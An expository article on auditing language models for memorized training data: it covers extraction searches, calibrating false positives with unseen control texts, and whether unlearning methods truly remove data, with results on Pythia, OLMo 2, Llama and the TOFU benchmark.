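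The success rate for texts with one error hardly depends on suffix length. With Pythia 2.8B, it was 6.6% for suffixes of 10 tokens, 5.4% for 20 and 6.0% for 50. Chen and Shokri also report that neither top-k sampling nor beam search did significantly better than their method. But they let each method submit only one answer, choosing the most probable of ten samples or the best result of a beam search that kept four partial texts. The comparison is fair for an attacker who gets one attempt, but it doesn't cover one who can check several candidates, which is where a search has its main advantage.

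Someone who can verify guesses also needs fewer of them when greedy decoding makes fewer errors. To recover a ten-token suffix with one error, they can replace the top-ranked token at one position with one of the next 19 and let greedy decoding continue from there. There are 10 × 19 = 190 ways to do this, and one of them yields the suffix if the correct token ranks in the top 20. With two errors, there are about 16,000 combinations. In Chen and Shokri's tests of Pythia 6.9B, the correct token was in the top 20 at 72% to 82% of the positions where greedy decoding went wrong, depending on the kind of text. Membership decoding ranked it first at only 3% to 8% of those positions. If a secret can be verified, trying all the single-token corrections would expose far more than relying on the reference model to choose one.

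### The claim that 90% is partly memorized

Chen and Shokri also claim that about 90% of training sequences are partly memorized. Pythia 6.9B made no greedy errors on 10.5% of the suffixes, and they count the remaining 89.5% as partly memorized, including the 0.1% on which the model got all ten tokens wrong. By this rule, every text is fully or partly memorized, even one written after the model's training ended.

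The average ten-token suffix had 3.9 errors, so the model predicted about six of the ten tokens correctly. That accuracy alone doesn't show memorization, because fluent models also predict many tokens of unseen text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether its most likely next token was correct. It was correct for 65% of passages from the training data and 58% of passages from pages dated after the training data ended. If the model stayed 58% accurate over ten tokens, an unseen suffix would have about four errors, close to the average for the training suffixes in Chen and Shokri's experiment.

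OLMo 2 32B is larger and newer than Pythia 6.9B, and Cooper and colleagues tested only Wikipedia, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still show that a count of correct tokens means little without the same count for unseen text, which Chen and Shokri did not provide. Even a complete match can be a false positive when the suffix is this short. OLMo 2 32B reproduced all ten tokens in 7.54% of training passages, but also in about 1.8% of the newer ones.

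The same problem affects two patterns that Chen and Shokri attribute to memorization. Code and mathematics had fewer greedy errors than other text, and larger models had fewer than smaller ones. These patterns could also arise because code is easier to predict than prose and larger models are better at prediction. To support their reading, Chen and Shokri cite earlier research that found GitHub text easier to identify as training data than posts from the forum Hacker News. This is some evidence that the model had memorized more of the code, but it doesn't establish how much of any other text it had memorized.

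A smaller group, about 19% of the sequences, had one or two errors. These are more plausible candidates for partial memorization, and the experiments show that someone can extract a few of them. No one has tested whether they are more common in training data than in comparable unseen text.

### What a lower bound can support

A high lower bound is enough to conclude that a text can be extracted. If near matches have a total probability of at least 0.716, three queries have at least a 97% chance of producing one, and any near matches the search missed can only raise that chance. The search outputs a list of texts, so an auditor can also recalculate their probabilities for another temperature or *k*, and the new total is a lower bound for that setting.

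A low bound, or a bound of zero, does not show that a text is safe. For *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, counting near matches raised the share of the book that someone could extract with 100,000 queries per passage from 12.3% to 18.7%. But when Cooper and colleagues counted all the passages probable enough to indicate memorization, the near-match search covered only 51.5% of the book, while exact scoring covered 68.5%. Every exact match is also a near match, so the search missed passages, and the true near-match figure must be at least 68.5%.

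Running the one-pass calculation alongside the search repairs part of this at little cost. If the exact text is missing from the search's final list, the auditor can add its probability to the total, and the result is still a lower bound. (Small rounding differences between the two programs can affect the last digits.)

Lower bounds are also risky for comparing models, because the search may miss more in one model than in another. On Enron emails, it found 80% of the exactly extractable texts in Pythia 1B and 94% in Pythia 12B. From the 7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the exact extraction rate rises 2.3-fold when measured by the one-pass calculation, but 2.6-fold when measured by the search. Part of the apparent growth in leakage with model size therefore comes from the search working better on larger models.

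To argue that extraction is unlikely, an auditor needs an upper bound on its probability. One version of the search discards partial texts that can no longer become near matches. It also drops some that still could, because it has room for only a limited number. Adding the probability of those texts to the lower bound gives the upper bound. If the upper bound is below the limit in the audit's written claim, the text passes for that prompt and decoding method. Cooper and colleagues warn that this upper bound is often very loose. If the limit falls between the two bounds, the auditor can search again and keep more partial texts. If it still falls between them, the report should list the text as unresolved.

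## Telling memorized text from text that is merely predictable

Extra decoding methods and wider searches find memorized text that a single greedy output would miss, but they also turn up more text that the model never memorized.

### More attempts, more false alarms

Suppose a model has never seen an email, but the wording is so conventional that the model gives its last 50 tokens a probability of 0.00001. A single query will almost certainly not produce them, but 100,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing them at least once. Testing more decoding methods has a similar effect. If one method wrongly flags 0.1% of unmemorized texts, an audit of 10,000 such texts will produce 10 false alarms on average. Twenty methods with the same error rate could produce up to 200, or fewer if they tend to flag the same texts.

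*Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* reports that stronger extraction attacks often find more text but also tend to have higher false-positive rates. At a fixed false-positive rate, some compute-intensive attacks extract less than simple ones.

Mistaking predictable text for memorized text can lead a developer to the wrong remedy. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, point out that removing a record from the data or the model will mostly fail if the model produces the text because it is common.

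*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Each model received a detailed summary of every excerpt and generated 100 outputs per excerpt. Any run of five or more words that matched the book anywhere counted toward the total. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that five-word runs are often ordinary English and that the summaries supplied many of the words. The combined outputs are also about 100 times as long as the book, which creates many opportunities for chance matches.

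In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, even though no single output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Other outputs reproduced hundreds of consecutive words, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. But the experiment did not include books published after the models' training, so nobody can tell how much of the headline figure comes from memorization.

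### Comparing with text the model has never seen

An extraction test needs a comparison with text the model was not trained on. Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of these and on 70.6% of the openings of 3,000 entries from after the training data ended. Without the second test, a researcher could have reported the first result as a 70% extraction rate.

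They propose including this comparison in every claim of memorization. The auditor collects control texts that match the tested texts in kind, format and length but are known to be absent from the training data. The auditor then scores both groups with the same model, decoding method and rule for choosing prompts, and uses the control scores to set a threshold. Only a text that scores above the threshold counts as memorized.

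With this comparison, an auditor doesn't need a separate rule against prompts that ask for repetition. If a prompt makes all texts easier to produce, it also raises the control scores and therefore the threshold.

### Turning control scores into a threshold

For texts drawn from a larger population, such as a company's emails, the comparison gives a conformal *p*-value. With *N* controls, the *p*-value of a tested text *s* is

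$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls, and the three highest extraction probabilities among them are 0.004, 0.0009 and 0.0002. Three tested emails would get these results:

| Extraction probability of the email | Controls at least as high | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
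| 0.0005 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

The 1 in the formula counts the tested email itself. If the model had never seen that email, its score would come from the same distribution as the control scores, so it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking and would come first one time in 20. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can therefore claim memorization for the first email but not the other two, because only the first scored above 0.004, the highest control score.

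With 19 controls, the *p*-value cannot be lower than 0.05, however high the email's score. A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only under three conditions. The controls must be absent from the training data, including as near-copies. The auditor must select them by the same rule as the tested texts, so that the score of a tested text the model had not seen would be interchangeable with the controls' scores. The auditor must also fix the whole procedure and the acceptable false-positive rate before looking at any scores.

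Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold's actual false-positive rate exceeds the limit for 44% of possible control sets, though it stays below 0.18% for 95% of them.

The guarantee also applies to each text separately. With a limit of 0.1% per text, an audit of 10,000 unmemorized texts would produce about 10 false alarms on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a limit of 0.0005% per text and about 200,000 controls. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, is less demanding because it limits only the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. Cooper and colleagues note that it can use one shared set of controls if the scores have no ties, as under plain sampling at temperature 1.

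A developer usually knows that the tested records were in the training data. The test can then show that the model gives a record a higher probability than it gives almost any comparable unseen record.

### Keeping the best of several decoding methods

An auditor who runs four decoding methods will naturally keep the highest score for each text, and needs to do the same for the controls. If 1% of unmemorized texts exceed the threshold under each method, up to 4% exceed it under at least one. Comparing a text's highest score with control scores from a single method would therefore produce up to four times as many false alarms as the auditor intended.

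Cooper and colleagues allow a text's score to be its highest over many prompts, as long as each control's score is chosen the same way. An auditor can extend this to decoding methods by scoring every control under all four, keeping each control's highest score, and setting the threshold from those scores.

Including greedy decoding in the maximum can make the test useless, because a greedy score is always 0 or 1. Suppose greedy decoding reproduces 91 of 5,000 controls. All 91 then have a maximum score of 1. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, which is also 1, and no text can exceed it.

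The auditor can avoid this by calculating a separate *p*-value for each method and multiplying the smallest by the number of methods. If a text's smallest *p*-value among four methods is 0.0004, its corrected *p*-value is 0.0016. This correction is valid even when the methods often agree, though it is then stricter than necessary.

Choices made during the audit must also apply equally to the controls. If the auditor runs 10,000 more queries on any text whose first 1,000 look promising, the same rule must apply to each control. If the auditor searches for prompts, the controls need the same search. Cooper and colleagues ran such a comparison with a published test that counts a text as memorized if a search finds a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. After loosening the success rule slightly to get reliable results, they found such a prompt for a famous quotation from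 the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a control, a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained, although that prompt contained several words from the remark.

### Results at ten and fifty tokens

For their main experiment on populations, Cooper and colleagues sampled 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023 that were in OLMo 2 32B's training data. As controls, they used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They used a 50-token prefix for every passage and decoded greedily.

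| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee for this test. At ten tokens, predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions, though the comparison doesn't show which ones. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced one control, but that passage contained text from before the end of the training data. The true floor at that length is therefore probably below 0.04%.

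When the same passages are scored with top-k sampling (*k* = 40), the threshold depends heavily on suffix length. To hold false positives to 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95, because the model assigns probabilities close to 1 to some suffixes it was not trained on. A 50-token suffix needs a probability above only 0.0000089. Shorter suffixes produce far more matches, but after the false-positive rate is subtracted, the test finds memorization in 1.06% of passages with ten-token suffixes, compared with 2.64% with 50-token suffixes.

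For 50-token suffixes, 2.64% is nearly four times the greedy result of 0.70% after subtracting its floor. Much of what greedy decoding missed was memorized text, but someone would need about 340,000 queries for a 95% chance of sampling a passage right at the threshold.

### Four books

No false-positive rate applies to a single book, because its overlapping passages are not independent draws from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead scored every passage of a book that Llama 3.1 had trained on and every passage of a newer book by the same author. They removed passages of the newer book that quoted older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, one of the newer books, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then set the threshold at the newer book's highest remaining score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

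These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token suffixes:

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>-21</sup> | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>-27</sup> | 53.3% | 46.4% |
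| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10<sup>-24</sup> | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10<sup>-24</sup> | One passage | None reported |

Even a probability of 10<sup>-21</sup> is meaningful for a 50-token passage, because it corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% per token. No original passage in the newer novel scored higher. The result for *Killer Instinct* also supports the method, since that book was in the training data too and the test did not flag it merely for being a thriller in familiar prose.

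For the first three books, most of the memorized text is far above the threshold, so a somewhat higher threshold would not change the conclusion. The conclusion does depend on the newer book in each pair being a fair match. In two of the pairs, both books come from the same series and share characters and plot elements, but an author's style can still change over the years.

### Memorized and within reach

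If a model generates a passage with a probability of 10<sup>-21</sup>, a 95% chance of sampling it would require about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> queries. At 1,000 queries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 queries per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted verbatim.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if its score exceeds the threshold from a matched comparison and a fixed procedure produces it with near certainty, such as 95%, within a stated number of queries. The procedure can be sampling or another decoding method that takes a comparable amount of computation.

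The definition prevents two common mistakes, counting predictable text as extracted and counting text that nobody could obtain. But a privacy auditor also has to consider extraction methods that the audit didn't include. When the same researchers ran decoding-constrained beam search on *The Da Vinci Code*, using the equivalent of about 20 samples per passage, they recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim. Passages making up 1.8% of the book would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples, so an audit based only on sampling would have classed them as memorized but not extractable.

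A better search might recover more of the remaining text. The auditor should keep a list of records that are memorized but can't yet be extracted, and retest them when a more efficient method appears. This matters most for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone.

Requiring near certainty also hides smaller risks. A record with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries, so it does not count as extractable at the 95% level. If a model contains 1,000 such records and someone makes 100,000 queries for each, about 95 will appear. The auditor should set the threshold at the probability that the audit's written claim allows, even if that is much lower than 95%.

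### Completing text that was not in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can reproduce a text without having trained on it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on web pages and found about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it reproduced exactly from the first half under greedy decoding. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences when they deleted only exact copies, but about 1% when they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence.

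Liu and colleagues randomly chose a few sequences that a model could still complete after they were deleted from its training data. They searched the remaining data for the origin of these sequences and found near-copies of every one. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-copy has in effect been trained on the text, so completing it is evidence of memorization.

That is a good answer to the 40% figure but a less convincing one to the 1%, because the stricter deletion had also removed passages with small overlaps. But the sequences that remained were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A matched comparison would show that these were predictable rather than memorized, since the model would continue other Roman numerals just as well.

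A second experiment is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model on corrupted copies of a recent social media post, with about half of the tokens replaced at random. The model learned to complete the original post, although its training data contained no intact copy. The corrupted copies contained information about the post, but a search of the data for long exact matches would have missed it. A successful extraction can therefore show that the training data contained a text's content without showing which document supplied it. For the same reason, deleting one copy of an email from the training data may not protect the sender if the text survives in a forwarded thread.

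*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures how much information a model can store about its particular training data, as opposed to general patterns. It estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also predicts that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included. This is compatible with the Wikipedia results, where the test found memorization in only a few percent of passages.

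### Finding true controls

Controls usually come from text dated after the training cutoff, but that text can contain older material, as 12 of the 5,000 controls in the Wikipedia experiment did. Removing those 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where the highest control score sets the threshold.

Controls that are harder to predict than the tested texts cause the opposite error. They score too low, so the threshold is too low and false positives exceed the stated rate. New Wikipedia entries may have this problem because they describe people and events that the model has never encountered. The spam-filter emails that Hayes and colleagues used as unseen text may have it too. Sometimes no close match can exist. Cooper and colleagues observe this of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because there will be no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle. An auditor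 can use other unseen mysteries instead, but should then make a weaker claim.

A developer can do better by randomly setting aside some records before training. To keep near-copies of those records out of the training data, the developer has to set aside whole email threads rather than single messages. Hu, Wang and colleagues use synthetic substitutes for the tested texts and limit the expected share of false discoveries. That could help an auditor who has no records that were left out of training, but only if the synthetic text is as predictable as the real text would be to a model not trained on it.

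For numbers that someone assigned at random, an auditor can limit the false-positive rate without controls. In the earlier example, the model gave the telephone extension 4719 a probability of 0.0855. At most 11 of the 10,000 possible extensions can have a probability that high, because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1. If the model had no information about the extension, the chance that the extension would be among them is at most 0.11%. Four random digits can therefore provide stronger evidence of memorization than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose. The auditor should leave out predictable digits, such as an area code, and multiply the limit by the number of decoding methods tried.

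Tiwari and colleagues also use no controls. They divide a suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data. A low ratio means the model produces the suffix in many contexts. Maricato's check with unrelated prefixes relies on the same idea. A passage ending in the name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate prosecutor, had a ratio of 3, while one ending in "the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would classify as memorized were merely common by this measure. The share was highest for four-token names.

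In 50 test cases, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with a more rigorous measure that requires retraining the model without each text. But the ratio can also be high for a suffix that is easy to predict from its own prefix and rare elsewhere, such as the next numbers in a long count. Tiwari and colleagues also set their cut-off from the average ratio of some easily predicted suffixes, which doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. The method is useful for deciding which texts to examine first, but the 55–90% range is not a reliable estimate of what share of extraction results are false alarms.

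### When a text fails the test

Text that fails the memorization test may still be easy to extract. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold for ten-token suffixes was 0.95. A training suffix with a probability of 0.9 would fail, even though the model would produce it in nine queries out of ten. If the suffix contained a patient's diagnosis, the output would expose the patient whether the model had memorized the diagnosis or inferred it from the prefix.

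The test limits false claims of memorization but not how much memorization it misses. A record that fails the test might pass under another prompt or decoding method, as with a failed extraction, or with cleaner controls. The auditor should therefore compare every record's extraction probability with the audit's exposure limit, even if the record fails the test.

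## Testing whether a model has forgotten what it was made to unlearn

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to retrain the model without it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this computationally infeasible for modern language models. A developer who has to delete someone's data will therefore probably try unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data, known as the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean exactly this, and that it succeeds when the changed model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained on the remaining data.

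Most testers use an easier check. They ask the unlearned model about the forget set, decode greedily, and count a wrong answer as success. This check can miss extractable text for the reasons already given, and the way unlearning works makes a miss more likely.

### How an answer loses first place but stays within reach

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses this procedure on the forget set. This can ruin the model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always". Negative preference optimization (NPO), a widely used refinement, avoids this by making smaller updates against an answer once its probability has fallen well below its original level.

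Suppose we ask a model what someone's father did for a living, and it gives "paramedic" a probability of 0.60, "nurse" 0.25 and all other words 0.15. Unlearning lowers "paramedic" to 0.20. If "nurse" and the other words keep their relative proportions, their probabilities double, and "nurse" rises to 0.50. Greedy decoding now produces "nurse", so the model passes a test that uses it. Someone who samples at temperature 1 still gets "paramedic" in one of five queries on average, and has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 14.

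Reducing the target's probability to zero doesn't necessarily help. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) derives the runner-up's new probability by dividing its old probability by one minus the target's old probability, which here gives 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. If the runner-up is a synonym, the model still reveals the secret in other words. This calculation assumes that the remaining outputs keep their relative proportions, which may understate the effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gradient ascent also takes probability away from unlikely outputs and concentrates it on the most likely one.

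Li and colleagues found that answers from a model unlearned with NPO stayed closer in meaning to the original answers than a retrained model's did. In one case, the original model's answer was that an invented author wrote her books in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." It gave this answer under greedy decoding, so the failure to detect what it retained came from scores that measure similar wording, not from the decoding method.

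A model can leak a longer answer after generating a single unlikely token. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked an unlearned model the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of only 0.18, but after "£45.5" it gave the final "0" a probability of 0.86. These are averages over just two samples, but they show the same pattern as the Pythia passage where greedy decoding went wrong at the 37th token. Unlearning can lead a model to choose a wrong token at the start of an answer while leaving its memory of the rest intact.

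### Bounding the leakage from sampled answers

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed replacing the greedy answer with a statistical bound. They sample *n* answers to a question, count the leaks, and use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, to calculate the highest leak probability compatible with that count. They used 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, which gives a bound of 0.45% if no answer leaks.

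They applied this to a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10%.

With 1,024 answers, the upper bound passes 10% only when about 80 of them leak, so the model must have produced the keyword in roughly 8% or more of its answers to those questions. The bound is therefore not high merely because the sample is small. The experiment doesn't show how many of the keywords a model that had never read the books would have guessed. The bound also applies only to top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9, the setting that produced the samples.

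Scholten and colleagues also tested TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. On individual questions, pairs of unlearning methods with the same greedy score had very different distributions of sampled scores. Over the whole benchmark, the greedy score for two gradient-ascent methods matched the average sampled score but did not show how much the sampled scores varied.

For graded scores such as these, they use a second bound, which adds a margin to the share of answers above a chosen score. With 1,024 answers and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so this bound can't fall below 4.7% even if no answers leak. An auditor who can classify each answer as a leak or not should use the first bound, which is about ten times tighter when no answers leak.

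### The worst of *k* answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues score each answer from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete leakage. Their measure, leak@*k*, is the expected highest score among *k* independent answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. When scores can only be 0 or 1, leak@*k* is the chance of at least one leak in *k* answers, which the miss-probability formula also gives.

To estimate it, they draw *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and average the highest score over every possible set of *k* of them. If *s*<sub>(1)</sub> to *s*<sub>(*n*)</sub> are the scores from lowest to highest, *s*<sub>(*i*)</sub> is the highest score in every set that combines it with *k* − 1 of the answers ranked below it. The estimate for one question is therefore

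$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,s_{(i)}$$

where each term in tall brackets counts the ways to choose the lower number of items from the upper number. Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, and *k* is 2. There are six pairs of answers. One pair has a highest score of 0, two have 0.4 and three have 1, so the average is 3.8/6, or 0.63. A tester could instead draw just two answers and keep the higher score. That is also correct on average, but it varies more from run to run.

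Leak@*k* gives great weight to rare leaks. If one answer in 200 leaks, a random set of 128 includes it 64% of the time, so the question scores 0.64. Scoring errors also raise the result. If the scorer wrongly flagged one answer in 200 on average, a model that leaked nothing would have a leak@128 of about 0.47. Auditors should therefore read a sample of the flagged answers.

### Three benchmarks and many decoding settings

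Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question on three benchmarks and calculated leak@*k* for values of *k* up to 128.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Model | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 of the 200 invented authors (400 questions) | Llama 3.2 1B | Whether the answer implies the correct one |
| MUSE-News | BBC news articles (100 questions) | Llama 2 7B | Share of the answer's keywords present |
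| WMDP | Hazardous biological knowledge | Zephyr 7B | Multiple-choice accuracy, and a language model's grading |

The evaluation on TOFU used a classifier that checks whether one sentence implies another. Scores based on shared words were rejected because one wrong word can change an answer's meaning. For example, a model that said an author "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", when the correct genre was historical fiction, scored 0.8 out of 1 on word overlap. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge confirmed the pattern.

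Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did when both were varied between 0 and 1. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat as *k* grew when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1. When top-p was 1, leakage rose with *k* even at temperature 0.2.

The choice of values explains much of this. At a top-p of 0.2, if the most probable token has a probability of at least 0.2, all the others are removed, so decoding is almost greedy and temperature has little effect. A temperature of 0.2 restricts sampling less. It raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling, so a token that was half as probable as the top one becomes 1/32 as probable, and 128 samples still have about a 98% chance of including it. The result shows that a very low top-p hides leakage. It doesn't conflict with Maricato's finding that top-p made little difference between 0.9 and 1, where the cut-off keeps most tokens that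 matter.

### What a model that never saw the data scores

These are the TOFU results at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with the greedy leakage rate for comparison. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with continued training on the data to keep, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO.

| Model | Greedy | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
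| GradDiff | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 is weaker evidence of forgotten answers coming back than it appears. The retrained model, which was not trained on those answers, also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622, an increase about 84% as large as NPO's.

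The rest is evidence against NPO. Its gap to the retrained model grows from 0.037 with one answer to 0.123 with 128. At 128 answers, the original model exceeds the retrained one by 0.264. NPO removed a little over half of that excess, and GradDiff about a fifth. Unlearning with these methods was incomplete, which is a weaker finding than that the information "reliably resurfaces".

Greedy decoding had already shown a gap of 0.107 between NPO and the retrained model. With 128 answers, BLUR-NPO scores 0.070 below the retrained model, so it gives the right answer less often than a model that never learned it. The greedy scores of 0.095 and 0.083 are misleading because they make BLUR-NPO look almost equivalent to retraining.

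The retrained model can score so highly because it guesses well, having trained on the other 180 authors, whose invented lives follow similar patterns. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same problem with a larger Llama model. GPT-4o judged the answers and was told to ignore anything guessable from the question, but it still found leaks in 23.75% of the retrained model's answers. For example, when asked whether one author's works had been made into films, the model correctly said that none had. Scorer errors may also add to the total, especially with 128 chances to make one.

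A correct guess still counts towards the exposure limit, but it does not count against the unlearning method, because it comes from other data and the model would still produce it after a perfect deletion.

### Why to report the gap

If unlearning means matching a retrained model, the result to report is the difference between the two models' scores on the same questions, with the same decoding method and number of queries. A score near zero can indicate failure. In the experiment with GPT-4o as judge, GradDiff leaked on none of the direct questions and NPO on 8.5%, while the retrained model leaked on 23.75%. The retrained model would almost never write GradDiff's answers. It gave their tokens a typical probability of 0.006, compared with 0.858 for the tokens of its own answers.

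Suppressing an answer too strongly can also reveal it. Suppose a retrained model gives each of 20 occupations a probability of 0.05, while an unlearned model gives "paramedic" 0.0001 and the others about 0.05. Anyone who can read the probabilities can identify the secret as the one answer with a much lower probability than the rest. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that methods that train directly against the correct answer leak information this way in multiple-choice tests.

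TOFU originally included a comparison between the unlearned model and a retrained one. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes TOFU's "forget quality" as the *p*-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models' outputs. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later studies for using TOFU's questions without the retrained model. Even with the retrained model, a high *p*-value can mean either that the models match or that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Reporting the size of the difference with a confidence interval helps distinguish these cases.

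The auditor should also compare the models question by question, because averages can hide large changes. Under greedy decoding, a model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19% of the TOFU questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues switched to sampling, the overall average hardly moved, but average leakage fell from 100% to 62.4% on those questions and rose from zero to 10.7% on the rest.

The other two benchmarks show why a baseline is needed. On MUSE-News, NPO's score rises from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, but the table with these figures leaves out the retrained model. Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples suggest it would score well too. Asked for the new number of a bus route that used to be 666, the retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples. It also answered that Vodafone had announced 11,000 job cuts.

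WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because its target is a field of knowledge instead of a defined set of training texts. On its multiple-choice questions, measured leakage can rise with *k* by chance alone, since someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Leakage from RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on forbidden topics, rose with *k* on these questions, but that rise is hard to interpret. It also rose when the model answered in its own words, which is better evidence. NPO stayed at 26%, close to chance, but its free answers were often gibberish.

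A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model can use matched controls, which are questions about comparable people who were never in the training data. The share of these questions that the unlearned model answers correctly estimates how much guessing contributes to its correct answers about the forget set. This estimate is weaker than one from a retrained model because unlearning may have changed how the model answers questions about the forget set specifically.

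### Repairs built against sampling

Scholten and colleagues' 2024 fix adds an entropy penalty to NPO on questions about the forget set. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A small reward for entropy elsewhere keeps other answers varied. The system also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its leading tokens exceeds 0.9.

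This makes sampled answers resemble the greedy one, so it helps only if the greedy answer is safe. It directly reduces the spread their test measures but doesn't require the model to lose the knowledge. The temperature rule is also not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can ignore it.

Partial model collapse, the method in the 2025 paper by Scholten and colleagues, doesn't use the forbidden answer. The model generates several answers to a question about the forget set, a scoring rule favours those least like the original model's answer, and the model trains on the one selected. Repeating this moves the model towards a narrow set of harmless answers.

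Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which is applied after ordinary unlearning. It samples 20 answers from the model to each TOFU question in the forget set, keeps those that leak what the model was meant to forget, and trains the model against them. It does this three times. The Li group's method, BS-S, also trains the model against its own answers, but it uses confident answers without first checking which of them leak.

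Reisizadeh and colleagues compared three of these repairs on TOFU. The last column shows the average score on questions the model should still answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
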